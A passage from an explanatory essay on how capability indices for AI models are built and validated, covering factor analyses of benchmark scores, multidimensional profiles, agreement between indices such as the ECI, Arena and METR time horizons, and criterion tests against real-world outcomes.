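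Ilić and Gignac (2024) had earlier found much the same pattern in a different population. They started with 3,862 models on a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. According to Kearns, they tried to sort the tests into abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, such as reasoning and reading, but could not get an acceptable fit. A structure with a general factor that affected every test, plus a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialist knowledge, did fit. The general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Most of these models are now obsolete, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

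More recent data supports the same conclusion. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to 156 models and 10 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis. Parallel analysis retained one factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. The paper interprets this partly as a problem with the benchmarks, since many of them seem to measure the same thing. This criticism is fair, because a strong general factor could mean that AI models have one main ability or that people keep writing similar tests.

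The ECI also predicts scores fairly well. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with the scores implied by its estimated capability. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the average *R*² was 0.81. The statistical model had already used these scores, so predicting new ones would be harder.

### Strengths that one number misses

Some of the errors in these predictions are systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimised for different things.

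Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a more systematic search for such patterns. Epoch ran a PCA on the data behind the ECI, using benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. The first component had only positive weights and accounted for about half the variance. The second had positive weights on benchmarks for AI agents, such as The Agent Company (0.42) and OSWorld (0.35), and negative weights on the video test VideoMME (−0.35) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26).

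The five models that scored highest on this second component were all versions of Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". This pattern fits the common view that Anthropic has concentrated on agents and coding. But the component was only borderline significant in a parallel analysis. Epoch also filled in each model's missing scores using the five models most similar to it. If a Claude model's nearest neighbours were mostly other Claude models, this method could exaggerate what Claude models have in common.

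Epoch uses the result to distinguish two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that raises it gets improvements everywhere. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

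This strongly affects how far one can trust an index. Suppose a hospital wants to use a model for a kind of task that no developer has trained for. A high ECI would be a good reason to expect success in the deep world, but only weak evidence in the contingent world, even if the ECI had perfectly predicted scores on every existing benchmark. Epoch suggests testing this with an unusual benchmark that models have not seen, but it is hard to know what is unusual for a model without knowing its training data.

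Krakauer looked for patterns in the five benchmarks after removing the first component. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, which Krakauer reads as a sign that the general factor had been masking specialised abilities. The average is weak evidence for this, because removing a component that weights five benchmarks about equally makes the residuals roughly cancel out, so their average correlation has to be about −1/4 even if they are pure noise. The positive correlations of 0.59 between GPQA Diamond and the maths test MATH, and 0.53 between GSM8K and the coding test HumanEval, are more interesting, but they also come from only 19 models.

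A single number fails most clearly when it is used to compare people with AI models. Most people do very well on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but score close to chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do well on GPQA and poorly on ARC-AGI. A single capability can't explain both results, because whoever had more of it would do better on both benchmarks.

Researchers outside Epoch designed the four-axis version of the ECI to deal with this. Its four skills are fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has its own weights for the four skills, and a strength in one skill can make up for a weakness in another. In this version, leading models are ahead of every human group in science. They are probably ahead of average people but behind experts in fluid intelligence.

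This version predicted left-out scores much better than a single index did, but its data included the human groups, which are the hardest cases for a single index. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence that it takes four numbers to describe the differences among AI models alone.

The four skills were also hard to estimate. The data contained only 6% of the possible scores, and repeated fits produced different sets of skills. To get a consistent answer, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill, and that a new release in a model family is usually better than the previous one. Even then, four of the ten runs disagreed with the rest about where people stood on agentic tasks. Although a single number may be too simple, the available data are barely enough to estimate four skills.

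### Separating capability from size

Kearns investigated whether the general factor really measures model size. The sample was unusually large, with 4,395 open models, but all the scores came from 19 subtasks of one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard. The subtasks are multiple-choice puzzles on subjects such as logic, sarcasm and the order of events.

In an ordinary factor analysis of these scores, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance. Larger models, as measured by their number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), tended to score higher on this factor, and size explained 47% of the variation in it. When Kearns adjusted every score for size, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

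Kearns's conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size seems too strong. Size explains less than half the variation in the factor, and the scores still correlate with each other after adjusting for size. If larger models do better because size makes them more capable in general, removing everything that size predicts would also remove part of that capability.

Kearns then proposes a "structured capabilities model" that keeps the two apart. Each capability has the form

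capability = *w* × log(number of parameters) + the part that size does not predict

Scores are an S-shaped function of these capabilities, with a separate error term for each subtask. The three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, so none dominated. They are fairly easy to interpret. The first mostly covers simple counting and reading tables, the second mostly sarcasm and judgements about causes, and the third mostly tracking objects through many steps.

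However, the dominant factor seems to have disappeared because Kearns transformed the scores to fit the S-shaped curve, not because of the information about size. Kearns also fitted a version with the curve but without size, and its split was almost identical, at 41%, 37% and 14%. This dependence on the transformation is a good reason not to attach much meaning to a figure like 72%.

To test prediction, Kearns held out one subtask at a time, fitted its relationship to the capabilities on the weakest 80% of scores, and predicted the top 20%. The structured model did better than an existing method based on principal components on 12 of the 19 subtasks, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. Predicting from size alone gave a much larger error of 3.561.

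The structured model's improvement over principal components was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), and about 70% of the difference in the averages came from a single subtask, on working out when events happened. The result is encouraging for the structured model but does not show that it generalises better. Generalising to a subtask of the same benchmark is also much easier than generalising to a new benchmark would be.

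### Separating capability from release date

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tests whether benchmarks based on paid work measure anything that other benchmarks miss. Zhu adjusted for release date rather than model size, because developers no longer publish the size of most leading models. Zhu set four hypotheses and their pass marks before the analysis, which used a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026.

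The study kept 421 configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four were economic: GDPval (professional work), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks), τ³-Banking (banking procedures) and τ²-Bench (other tasks with software tools). The other eight covered science, knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. Only 96 configurations had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and the main results apply to those.

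**Zhu found one dominant factor.** The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above the parallel analysis threshold of 1.79, and the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. Zhu extracted three factors to measure the first one's dominance, because a single extracted factor would account for all of the shared variance. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variance.

The exact figure depends on the method. It rose to 90.2% when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, and to 91.8% with an S-curve transformation of the percentage scores. A similar transformation had broken up the dominant factor in Kearns's data.

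The factor was closely related to release date, which accounted for about half of its variation (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting every benchmark for date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for this drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so the data is compatible with both no drop and a very large one. Zhu had required a drop of 15 points and reported the 14.9-point result as a failure. This near miss matters less than the width of the interval, especially as Zhu admits that the 15-point threshold came from a misreading of Kearns.

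**The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.** After the date adjustment, parallel analysis again kept only one factor. In an exploratory three-factor solution, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same factor, but so did AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its loading of 0.69 was higher than those of τ³-Banking (0.54) and τ²-Bench (0.50). Even this solution is therefore poor evidence for a distinct ability to do paid work.

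**Several factors still predicted economic scores better than one index did.** Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other 11. To keep the test fair, Zhu re-estimated the factors each round without the models whose scores were being predicted. The table shows the best result for each type of information.

| Information used to predict the held-out benchmark | *R*² | Typical error, in standard deviations |
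|---|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 0.459 | 0.741 |
| Mean score on the other benchmarks | 0.771 | 0.474 |
| Three factors | 0.808 | 0.433 |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.800 | 0.438 |

The three factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037, or about a sixth, compared with the mean score (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for three of the four benchmarks, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero.

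The factors improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average, so this result does not show that the economic benchmarks are special. When one economic benchmark was being predicted, the 11 predictors also included the other three. Predictions of Terminal-Bench v2.1 also drew on Terminal-Bench Hard, a similar set of command-line tasks that Zhu classed as scientific coding. Zhu notes that holding out all four economic benchmarks together would be a sharper test. Another useful test would compare the factors with a better single index than a plain mean, such as one with fitted weights.

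The result also depends on the prediction method. The figures above come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and keeps the weights small. Elastic net, another linear method, gave almost the same improvement. The result reversed with methods based on decision trees, where the three factors increased the squared error by 0.23 for random forests and by 0.18 for gradient boosting. Zhu gives more weight to the linear methods because they predicted best. This is reasonable, as tree-based methods often perform poorly on samples as small as 96, but the advantage of several factors would be more convincing if it did not depend on the choice of method.

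Parallel analysis can find only one factor even when three predict better, because it tests whether a second dimension is stronger than chance would make it, while the prediction test measures whether the extra detail helps. Part of Zhu's explanation is that 96 configurations are too few for parallel analysis to detect a weak factor. But the second eigenvalue was below 1, as in the imaginary table at the start of this section, so a larger sample with the same correlations would still yield one factor. For someone who only wants a rough ranking, an index that explains 77% of the variation may well be enough.

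### Factors describe a group of models

The ADeLe Team, which develops an alternative, points out a limitation of all these methods. Factor analysis can only detect abilities that vary between the models in the sample. If every model can write grammatical English, grammar will not appear as a factor, however much the benchmarks depend on it. An ability that every model lacks will not appear either. A study that finds one factor therefore shows that models differ mainly in one way, not that each model has only one ability.

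The factors can also change with the sample, so a factor found in one generation of models may not describe the next. Krakauer found that the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from late 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and in Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 the first component explained 79%.

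One way round this is to decide on the abilities in advance and rate how much of each one a question demands, as Prunty and colleagues did for workplace tasks. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, call their version of this ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". It works as follows:

1. A language model rates every question on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, understanding other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. Zhou and colleagues did this for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks.
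2. The AI model under test answers the questions. For each dimension, evaluators plot its success rate against the level of demand and use the curve to estimate its ability.
3. A predictor, trained on the AI model's past results, uses the ratings of a new question to estimate the chance of success.

Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities. A model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires level 4 in the second ability and the model has only level 2. Comparing the averages would lead us to expect success, since the model's mean level is 2.25 and the question's mean demand is 1.25.

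The ability estimates do not depend on which other models are in the sample, so a new release cannot change an old model's profile, though it can change an old model's ECI. The profiles also seem useful for prediction. When given one question that GPT-4o got right and one that it got wrong, both from tasks the predictor had not seen, the predictor assigned a higher chance of success to the question GPT-4o got right about 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Across the 15 models in the study, this rate ranged from 73% to 85%.

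ADeLe avoids the problem of finding factors, but researchers must choose its dimensions instead. Zhou and colleagues left out working memory and processing speed because they thought these were not very informative about AI, although *A Definition of AGI* counts both. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice matters less than it seems, because researchers can check which dimensions help to predict results. They can use that check to remove useless dimensions, but not to find ones that nobody thought of. The models in the study are also old now, and the team says the scales need updating for newer models and agents.

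A profile of 18 numbers does not replace an index for everyone. A journalist comparing two models, or a researcher plotting ten years of progress, would still have to combine the 18 numbers, which again raises the problem of how to weight them.

### A two-test procedure

Zhu turns the study's method into a procedure for checking whether a new benchmark measures something existing ones do not. The procedure requires only the models' scores and release dates.

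1. *Test the structure.* Adjust every benchmark for release date, then run a factor analysis that allows the factors to correlate. Check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor. It is best to fix the rule for keeping factors beforehand, since different rules can give very different answers. On Zhu's own data, parallel analysis kept one factor and a common statistical criterion, BIC, preferred four.

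2. *Test the prediction.* Hold out the new benchmark and predict it from the others, once with their mean score and once with several factors. Estimate the factors afresh for each round, without the models whose scores are to be predicted. Use a linear method and report a tree-based one beside it. The factors pass if the 95% interval for the reduction in error excludes zero.

In Zhu's interpretation, a benchmark that passes both tests adds a construct to the set. One that passes only the prediction test shares with the other benchmarks some structure that a single index misses, but has no factor of its own. The economic benchmarks roughly fit this case. A benchmark that fails both tests measures only the general progress that the other benchmarks already measure.

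The last of these conclusions does not always follow. For example, the first good benchmark for remembering things between sessions might be added to a set where nothing else tests memory. It could not form a factor, because a factor needs at least two benchmarks that share something. The other benchmarks could not predict its scores either, with one number or with several. It would fail both tests, as a redundant benchmark does, but because it measures something the others do not.

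The two cases are easy to tell apart if the producer also reports how well the mean score predicts the new benchmark. An *R*² of 0.95 would suggest the benchmark is redundant. An *R*² of 0.1 would mean that it measures something new or that its scores are mostly noise, and rerunning it on the same models would show which. If the scores are stable, this is the benchmark most worth adding to the index, even though it failed both tests.

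## Judging agreement between independent indices

If two indices have unrelated errors, they can agree closely only if both track something in which the models really differ. A small calculation shows how strong this evidence could be. Suppose each index is the sum of a common quantity *T* and an error of its own:

*I*₁ = *T* + *e*₁

*I*₂ = *T* + *e*₂

If the errors are equally large and unrelated to *T* and to each other, the correlation between the indices equals the share of each one's variance that comes from *T*. A correlation of 0.93 would then mean that each index correlates with *T* at √0.93, or about 0.96.

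*T* is whatever the two indices have in common, including any errors they share, so this result would be excellent only if *T* were capability. Shared errors could come from the same benchmarks, the same test formats, a common time trend, or developers who optimise for all the measures at once.

### How closely the indices agree

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses the ECI to measure how far the models in academic papers lag behind the best ones available, and checks the index against Arena ratings. Across the 53 models with both scores, the correlation was 0.934 (95% interval 0.889 to 0.962) and the rank correlation was 0.918. The agreement is encouraging because Arena relies on users' votes, which the ECI does not use.

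Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons. They used a random 60% or so of the models METR had measured to fit a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested the line on the rest. It had an *R*² of 0.85, roughly equivalent to a correlation of 0.92. The formula was

time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

where *C* is capability on the paper's original scale. A gain of about 0.19 units doubles the time horizon. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, now 20 ECI points apart by definition, were 0.84 units apart on that scale, so a doubling takes about 4.5 points, close to Epoch's rough figure of 5.

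Most single benchmarks predicted time horizons less well than the combined estimate did. GPQA Diamond had an *R*² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model, although it tests software work, as most of METR's tasks do. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The comparison probably favors the combined estimate somewhat, because it covered more models than most single benchmarks did, and a wider range of models tends to raise *R*².

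Predictions for particular models can also be far off even when *R*² is high. Suppose the time horizons in a sample have a standard deviation of three doublings. With an *R*² of 0.85, the typical error is 3 × √0.15, or about 1.2 doublings, so a prediction would often be wrong by a factor of two. According to the news site Aigazine, a later version of Epoch's map had an *R*² of 0.92 and predicted a time horizon of about 2.6 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured 293 minutes (about 4.9 hours), nearly twice as long.

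### Shared benchmarks

Two indices that share some benchmarks will agree to some extent even if the benchmarks are uncorrelated with each other. Suppose each index is a plain average of ten uncorrelated benchmarks, and five of the ten appear in both. If every benchmark has a variance of 1, each average has a variance of 10/100, or 0.1. The five shared benchmarks give the averages a covariance of 5/100, or 0.05. The correlation between the indices is therefore 0.05/0.1, or 0.5, although there is no general capability to measure.

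Real benchmarks do correlate, which changes the effect of the overlap. If *ρ* is the average correlation between different benchmarks and *k* is the number the indices share, the correlation between the indices is

(*k* + (100 − *k*)*ρ*) / (10 + 90*ρ*)

| Average correlation between different benchmarks | Indices share no benchmarks | Indices share five of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
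| 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The last row uses the average correlation that Epoch found among its benchmarks. At that level, almost any two broad averages would agree, so overlap hardly matters. A correlation of 0.93 between two benchmark indices is therefore roughly what one should expect, and it is weak evidence that either producer chose its tests well. Overlap matters more when the benchmarks agree less, as they probably do among models of similar ability.

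The overlap can also change between versions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which reconstructs missing scores for version 3.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, lists GPQA Diamond as one of the index's components. Epoch's index also includes that test, but version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index no longer uses it. Shared questions may therefore explain more of a 2025 correlation between the two indices than of a current one, so anyone who quotes the correlation should give the versions.

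Epoch AI reports that the ECI's correlations with its own input benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are a poor test of validity because each benchmark helped determine the index. METR's time horizon is now an ECI input too, so an independent comparison of the two requires first refitting the ECI without it.

### Shared test formats

Two tests with no questions in common can still agree because they ask for answers in the same way. Psychologists encountered this problem with questionnaires. If people who tend to agree with any statement score high on both an anxiety questionnaire and an anger questionnaire, the scores will correlate even if anxiety and anger are unrelated.

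In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one matrix. Here is an imaginary example with two skills and two formats:

| | Coding, multiple choice | Coding, open answer | Knowledge, multiple choice | Knowledge, open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, multiple choice | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Coding, open answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
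| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Knowledge, open answer | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1 |

The two coding tests correlate at 0.5 despite their different formats, which is evidence of convergent validity. Tests that differ in both skill and format correlate at only 0.3. But the two multiple-choice tests correlate at 0.7, although one measures coding and the other knowledge. In this example, a test's format is a better predictor of how it will rank models than the skill it measures.

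In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They assigned 17 benchmarks to four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 to seven safety concepts, such as bias and refusal. They could not build a full matrix because existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and format. Instead, they compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks for the same concept with the average between benchmarks for different concepts. They left out eight benchmarks because of saturation or formatting problems.

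Capability benchmarks for different concepts often agreed as closely as those for the same concept, except for summarisation. A check on individual questions gave a similar result. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues predicted held-out answers once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised the AUC by 0.011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both tested reasoning. Separating the abilities therefore improved predictions no more for a reasoning test and a knowledge test than for two reasoning tests.

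Zhu found much the same in 2026 data, where economic benchmarks correlated with academic ones almost as strongly as with one another.

Desai and colleagues then examined format, using the three concepts whose benchmarks came in more than one format. They distinguished multiple choice, open answers that had to match a key exactly, and open answers that a language model judged. In a regression that included both factors, sharing a format predicted agreement better than sharing a concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they only separated model-judged benchmarks from the others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell slightly below zero.

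This is good evidence that format matters, though three concepts are too few to show how much it matters in general. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the effect of general ability, which could make capability concepts look more alike than they are. The effect of format makes agreement between the ECI and Arena more informative than the same agreement between two collections of automatically scored tests would be.

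### A shared time trend

Two indices may agree mainly because both rise over time. Zhu adjusted for date inside a set of benchmarks, and a partial correlation does the same for a pair of indices:

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Here *r* is the correlation between the indices, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with release date. If *r* is 0.93, the results are as follows:

| Each index's correlation with release date (illustrative) | Correlation between the indices after adjusting for date |
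|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.71 | 0.86 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 |

Gringras and Salahshoor do not report how strongly the ECI and Arena ratings correlate with release date, so the correlations used here are only examples. If each index had a correlation of 0.71 with release date, date would explain half the variation in each, and the agreement between them would remain fairly strong after controlling for date. At 0.90, much of the agreement would disappear.

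There is some evidence on how closely release date alone tracks a capability index. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) studied whether 20 language models consistently prefer some tasks to others, and whether those preferences grow stronger with capability. It used the Artificial Analysis index to measure capability, then repeated the analysis with six other measures, one of which was release date. The index's rank correlations with the six ranged from 0.75, for Arena ratings, to 0.97, for GPQA Diamond and Artificial Analysis's own coding index. Release date's correlation with the index was therefore at least 0.75.

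Of the 15 relationships that Wang and colleagues examined, 14 kept the same sign under all six measures. This is reasonable evidence that their findings do not depend on one company's scoring, but much weaker evidence that the indices measure capability, because a list of release dates passed the same check.

An index meant to track progress should keep the trend, but two indices can correlate simply because both rise over time. The number of people using chatbots has also risen since 2023, for example, and would correlate with both. It is therefore best to report the correlation with and without adjusting for the trend.

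### Developers who optimise for every measure

A developer that wants its new model to look good has reason to improve its benchmark scores, its Arena rating and its results on METR's tasks. If companies with more money and staff do more of this, all three measures will rise together. Some of the gains will be real improvements, but others may come from practice that helps only on tests.

Suppose capability and test-only practice each contribute a variance of 1 to both indices, and each index has its own error with a variance of 0.15. The correlation between the indices is then 2/2.15, or 0.93. But each index's correlation with capability is only 1/√2.15, or 0.68, compared with 0.96 in the example at the start of this section. The correlation between the indices is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

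A better check is to compare the index with a test that developers have had no chance to practise for. *AI GameStore* (2026), which evaluates models on games made for people, comes closer to this than another exam would. Its overall ranking correlated at 0.94 with that of the Artificial Analysis index, and its scores correlated at 0.81. However, it covered only seven models, so the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.97 for the score correlation. *AI GameStore* rightly calls the result preliminary.

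Looking at individual developers would be more informative. If one company's models did well on every familiar measure but consistently fell behind on new tests, that would suggest practice that improves only test scores. The conflicting estimates of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones raise the question of whether this is happening.

### Disagreement among similar models

A high overall correlation between indices can hide a lot of disagreement about models released a few months apart. People are more likely to be choosing between models like these, and they rarely need an index to know that a model from 2026 is better than one from 2023.

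In the simple case described earlier, two indices correlate at 0.93 because 93% of each one's variance comes from *T*. If we include only models released around the same time, and this cuts the spread of *T* to a third, the variance from *T* falls to a ninth, from 0.93 to about 0.10. The error variance stays at 0.07, so the correlation drops to 0.10/0.17, or about 0.6, although neither index has become less accurate.

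If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the probability that two indices put a random pair of models in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

Two indices with a correlation of 0.93 rank about 12% of model pairs in opposite orders. At a correlation of 0.6, the share rises to about 30%, so a buyer who consulted both indices about similar models would often get conflicting results.

*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.21 between one benchmark's accuracy and estimated capability among models in a narrow band of ability. All five benchmarks with suitable data were most informative about models below the top tenth of those tested. This makes close comparisons especially difficult at the frontier, where people care about them most.

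*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Perlitz and colleagues showing that measured agreement between benchmarks also depends on how many models are compared, which models are chosen, and whether the comparison covers the whole ranking or only the top.

The overall correlation between indices may also be a poor guide to how well they agree within a model family. Customers often have to decide whether the larger version of a model is worth the price. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers that had tested one model when a sibling with a higher ECI was already available, counting only siblings released within 90 days of each other. The median gap between the tested model and its sibling was 12.63 points on the ECI, 111.89 on Arena and zero on the Artificial Analysis index. The Arena gap implies that users would prefer the sibling about 66% of the time.

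This apparent disagreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the medians are over 4,014 papers rather than over different pairs of models. More than half of those papers (2,588) involve the same pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the median ECI gap is just the gap between these two models. The pair also accounts for more than half of the papers in the Artificial Analysis comparison, so the zero seems to mean only that both models had the same score in that dataset.

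Gringras and Salahshoor do not explain the tie. GPT-4 was clearly the better model, so the tie seems more likely to come from a problem with old scores, or with matching them to the right models, than from a real disagreement between the indices. The positive ECI gap is not informative, because the study included only siblings with a higher ECI. A better test would count each pair of models once and choose the pairs without using any of the three measures.

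### Whether the ECI and time horizons share an artefact

Two indices that correlate almost perfectly can still both misstate the speed of progress, because their scales may be stretched in the same place. Epoch AI describes the 2024 acceleration it found in the ECI as consistent with the one in METR's time horizon, but Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that changes in the tests could have produced both.

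METR's suite combines very short software actions with longer tasks. A longer task is a bit like a chain of short ones, so small improvements in reliability compound. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. At 95% per step, its success rate rises to about 60%. Steady progress could therefore start to look faster once models had mastered most of the short actions. Lewis finds that the trend in METR scores bends at about 25%, which is roughly where the short actions end and the longer tasks begin.

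Something similar may have happened to the ECI. Many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards test maths, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit reasoning models especially well. On average, these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If the new benchmarks shifted the meaning of "general capability" towards the strengths of the new models, the index would rise faster than before.

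The main reply is that the ECI's formula allows for steeper slopes, so they should not distort the capability estimates if the statistical model fits. The difference in slopes may also come from how the slopes are estimated. Most of the models in the data have an ECI near 150, and a benchmark that is far too easy or too hard for them gives little information about its slope, so the fit may make that slope too shallow. Lewis acknowledges both possibilities and calls the evidence far from conclusive.

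Epoch's other checks are hard to interpret. A set of maths benchmarks also showed an acceleration, while WeirdML did not. Lewis notes that WeirdML has a relatively shallow slope, as the artefact explanation would predict. But the lack of acceleration could equally mean that progress on its kind of task really was steady.

A commenter on the post thought the two measures express the same thing in different units. That would explain why they agree, but it would also make them less useful as checks on each other. The correlation between them cannot show whether the bend came from the models or the tests, because it would stay high in either case.

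### How to report agreement

A single correlation is not enough to show that two indices support each other. A useful report would take four steps.

1. List what the indices share, including benchmarks, formats, sources of data and model settings. If they have benchmarks in common, refit one index without them. For the ECI, the list might start like this:

| Compared with the ECI | Shared tests | Similarity of format |
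|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings | None | Low, because Arena uses votes |
| METR's time horizon | The time horizon is now an ECI input | Moderate, because many ECI benchmarks also set tasks for agents |
| Artificial Analysis index | Depends on the version; GPQA Diamond in 3.0 | High, because both rely mostly on scored tests |

Models' reasoning settings can also affect the measured agreement. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) compares a teamwork score with the Artificial Analysis index and finds a correlation of 0.92 over 17 models. The index scores came from each model's highest reasoning setting, which was not always the setting used in the teamwork test. For the ten models with index scores at the matching setting, the correlation was 0.85, though some of the difference may come from having fewer models.

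2. Compare models released within the same period, such as six months, and give the number of models and an interval. There may be too few models in one period for a reliable answer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports that one safety metric's correlation with the MMLU exam was 0.85 on the first nine models and 0.16 on twenty. One solution is to subtract each period's average score from the scores of its models, then combine the periods. This uses all the data without counting the general improvement from one period to the next as agreement.

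3. Show the largest disagreements. Use one index to predict the other, and list the models for which the prediction was furthest off, along with the uncertainty in both scores. If most of them come from one developer or are good at the same kind of task, the indices probably differ in what they measure. If they have nothing in common and their intervals are wide, chance is a better explanation.

4. Include a measure that ought to differ. If it correlates with an index as strongly as another capability index does, the agreement between the indices is not very specific. The teamwork score is a good example, since its correlation with the Artificial Analysis index is about as high as the ECI's with Arena. Capable models may well be better teammates, but one part of the score, handling conflict, went in the opposite direction. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest index score of the 17 models and came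 only fourth in teamwork.

The fourth step can also show that a specialised test adds less than its name suggests. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests how well models predict events in simulated worlds. In its cleanest comparison, scores on the test correlated at 0.634 with the ECI and 0.630 with a benchmark of real-world forecasting. If the test mainly measured forecasting skill, one would expect a higher correlation with the other forecasting benchmark. Desai and colleagues found a clearer failure in BBQ, a test of social bias, whose accuracy scores ranked models more like reasoning benchmarks than like other bias benchmarks.

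Some tests do measure something that a general capability index would miss. Desai and colleagues also compared tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they refuse harmless ones. Models that did well on the first tended to do badly on the second, as one would expect if some models are more cautious than others. A general capability score could not have predicted both results.

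## Checking an index against real work and real harm

A criterion test compares an index with an outcome people care about for its own sake, such as hours saved or reports a client accepts. Zhu instead used some benchmark scores to predict others, and acknowledges that this leaves open whether the scores predict independently assessed professional work. Arena ratings have a similar limitation, since users' votes do not show whether an answer helped them.

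### How to run a criterion test

1. *Name the outcome before looking at any results.* If an index is unrelated to 20 independent outcomes, there is still a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) that at least one relationship will pass the usual 5% significance test. The outcome should include costs. A model that writes a report in a minute saves little time if someone spends an hour checking it.

2. *Measure the outcome without benchmarks.* The outcome must not be an input to the index either, as METR's time horizon now is for the ECI.

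3. *Predict results for models that played no part in the fitting.* Researchers can estimate the relationship between the index and the outcome on older models, write down predictions for new ones, and only then collect the new results. Leaving out all of one developer's models is a harder test, because models from one company tend to resemble each other.

4. *Compare the index with simpler predictors.* These could include release date, price or a single relevant test. One way is to fit

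outcome = *a* + *b* × release date + *c* × index + error

and check whether including the index reduces the error on new models. The index and release date are hard to separate if they rise together. With a correlation of 0.9 between them, the standard error of *c* is 1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3, times as large as it would be if they were unrelated.

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, followed much of this design. They asked whether four popular tests of common sense, including WinoGrande, predict how well 23 models do on eight tasks that should require common sense. They fitted the relationship on five model families and used it to predict results for the sixth, checking whether the common-sense scores improved on predictions from model size and three unrelated benchmarks. The scores helped most on tasks about false beliefs and physically plausible stories, but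 helped little with sarcasm. Revised versions of the four tests, meant to fix known faults, did not predict better.

The outcomes in this study were themselves multiple-choice tests, and one had only 31 questions. A score of 50% on 31 questions has a standard error of 9 percentage points, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

The main limitation is usually the small number of models. The table gives approximate 95% intervals for two observed correlations. The lower correlation, 0.41, is what a correlation of 0.8 would fall to if the models covered only a third of the original range of capability.

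| Number of models | Interval for a correlation of 0.8 | Interval for a correlation of 0.41 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.22 to 0.96 | −0.42 to 0.86 |
| 13 | 0.45 to 0.94 | −0.19 to 0.78 |
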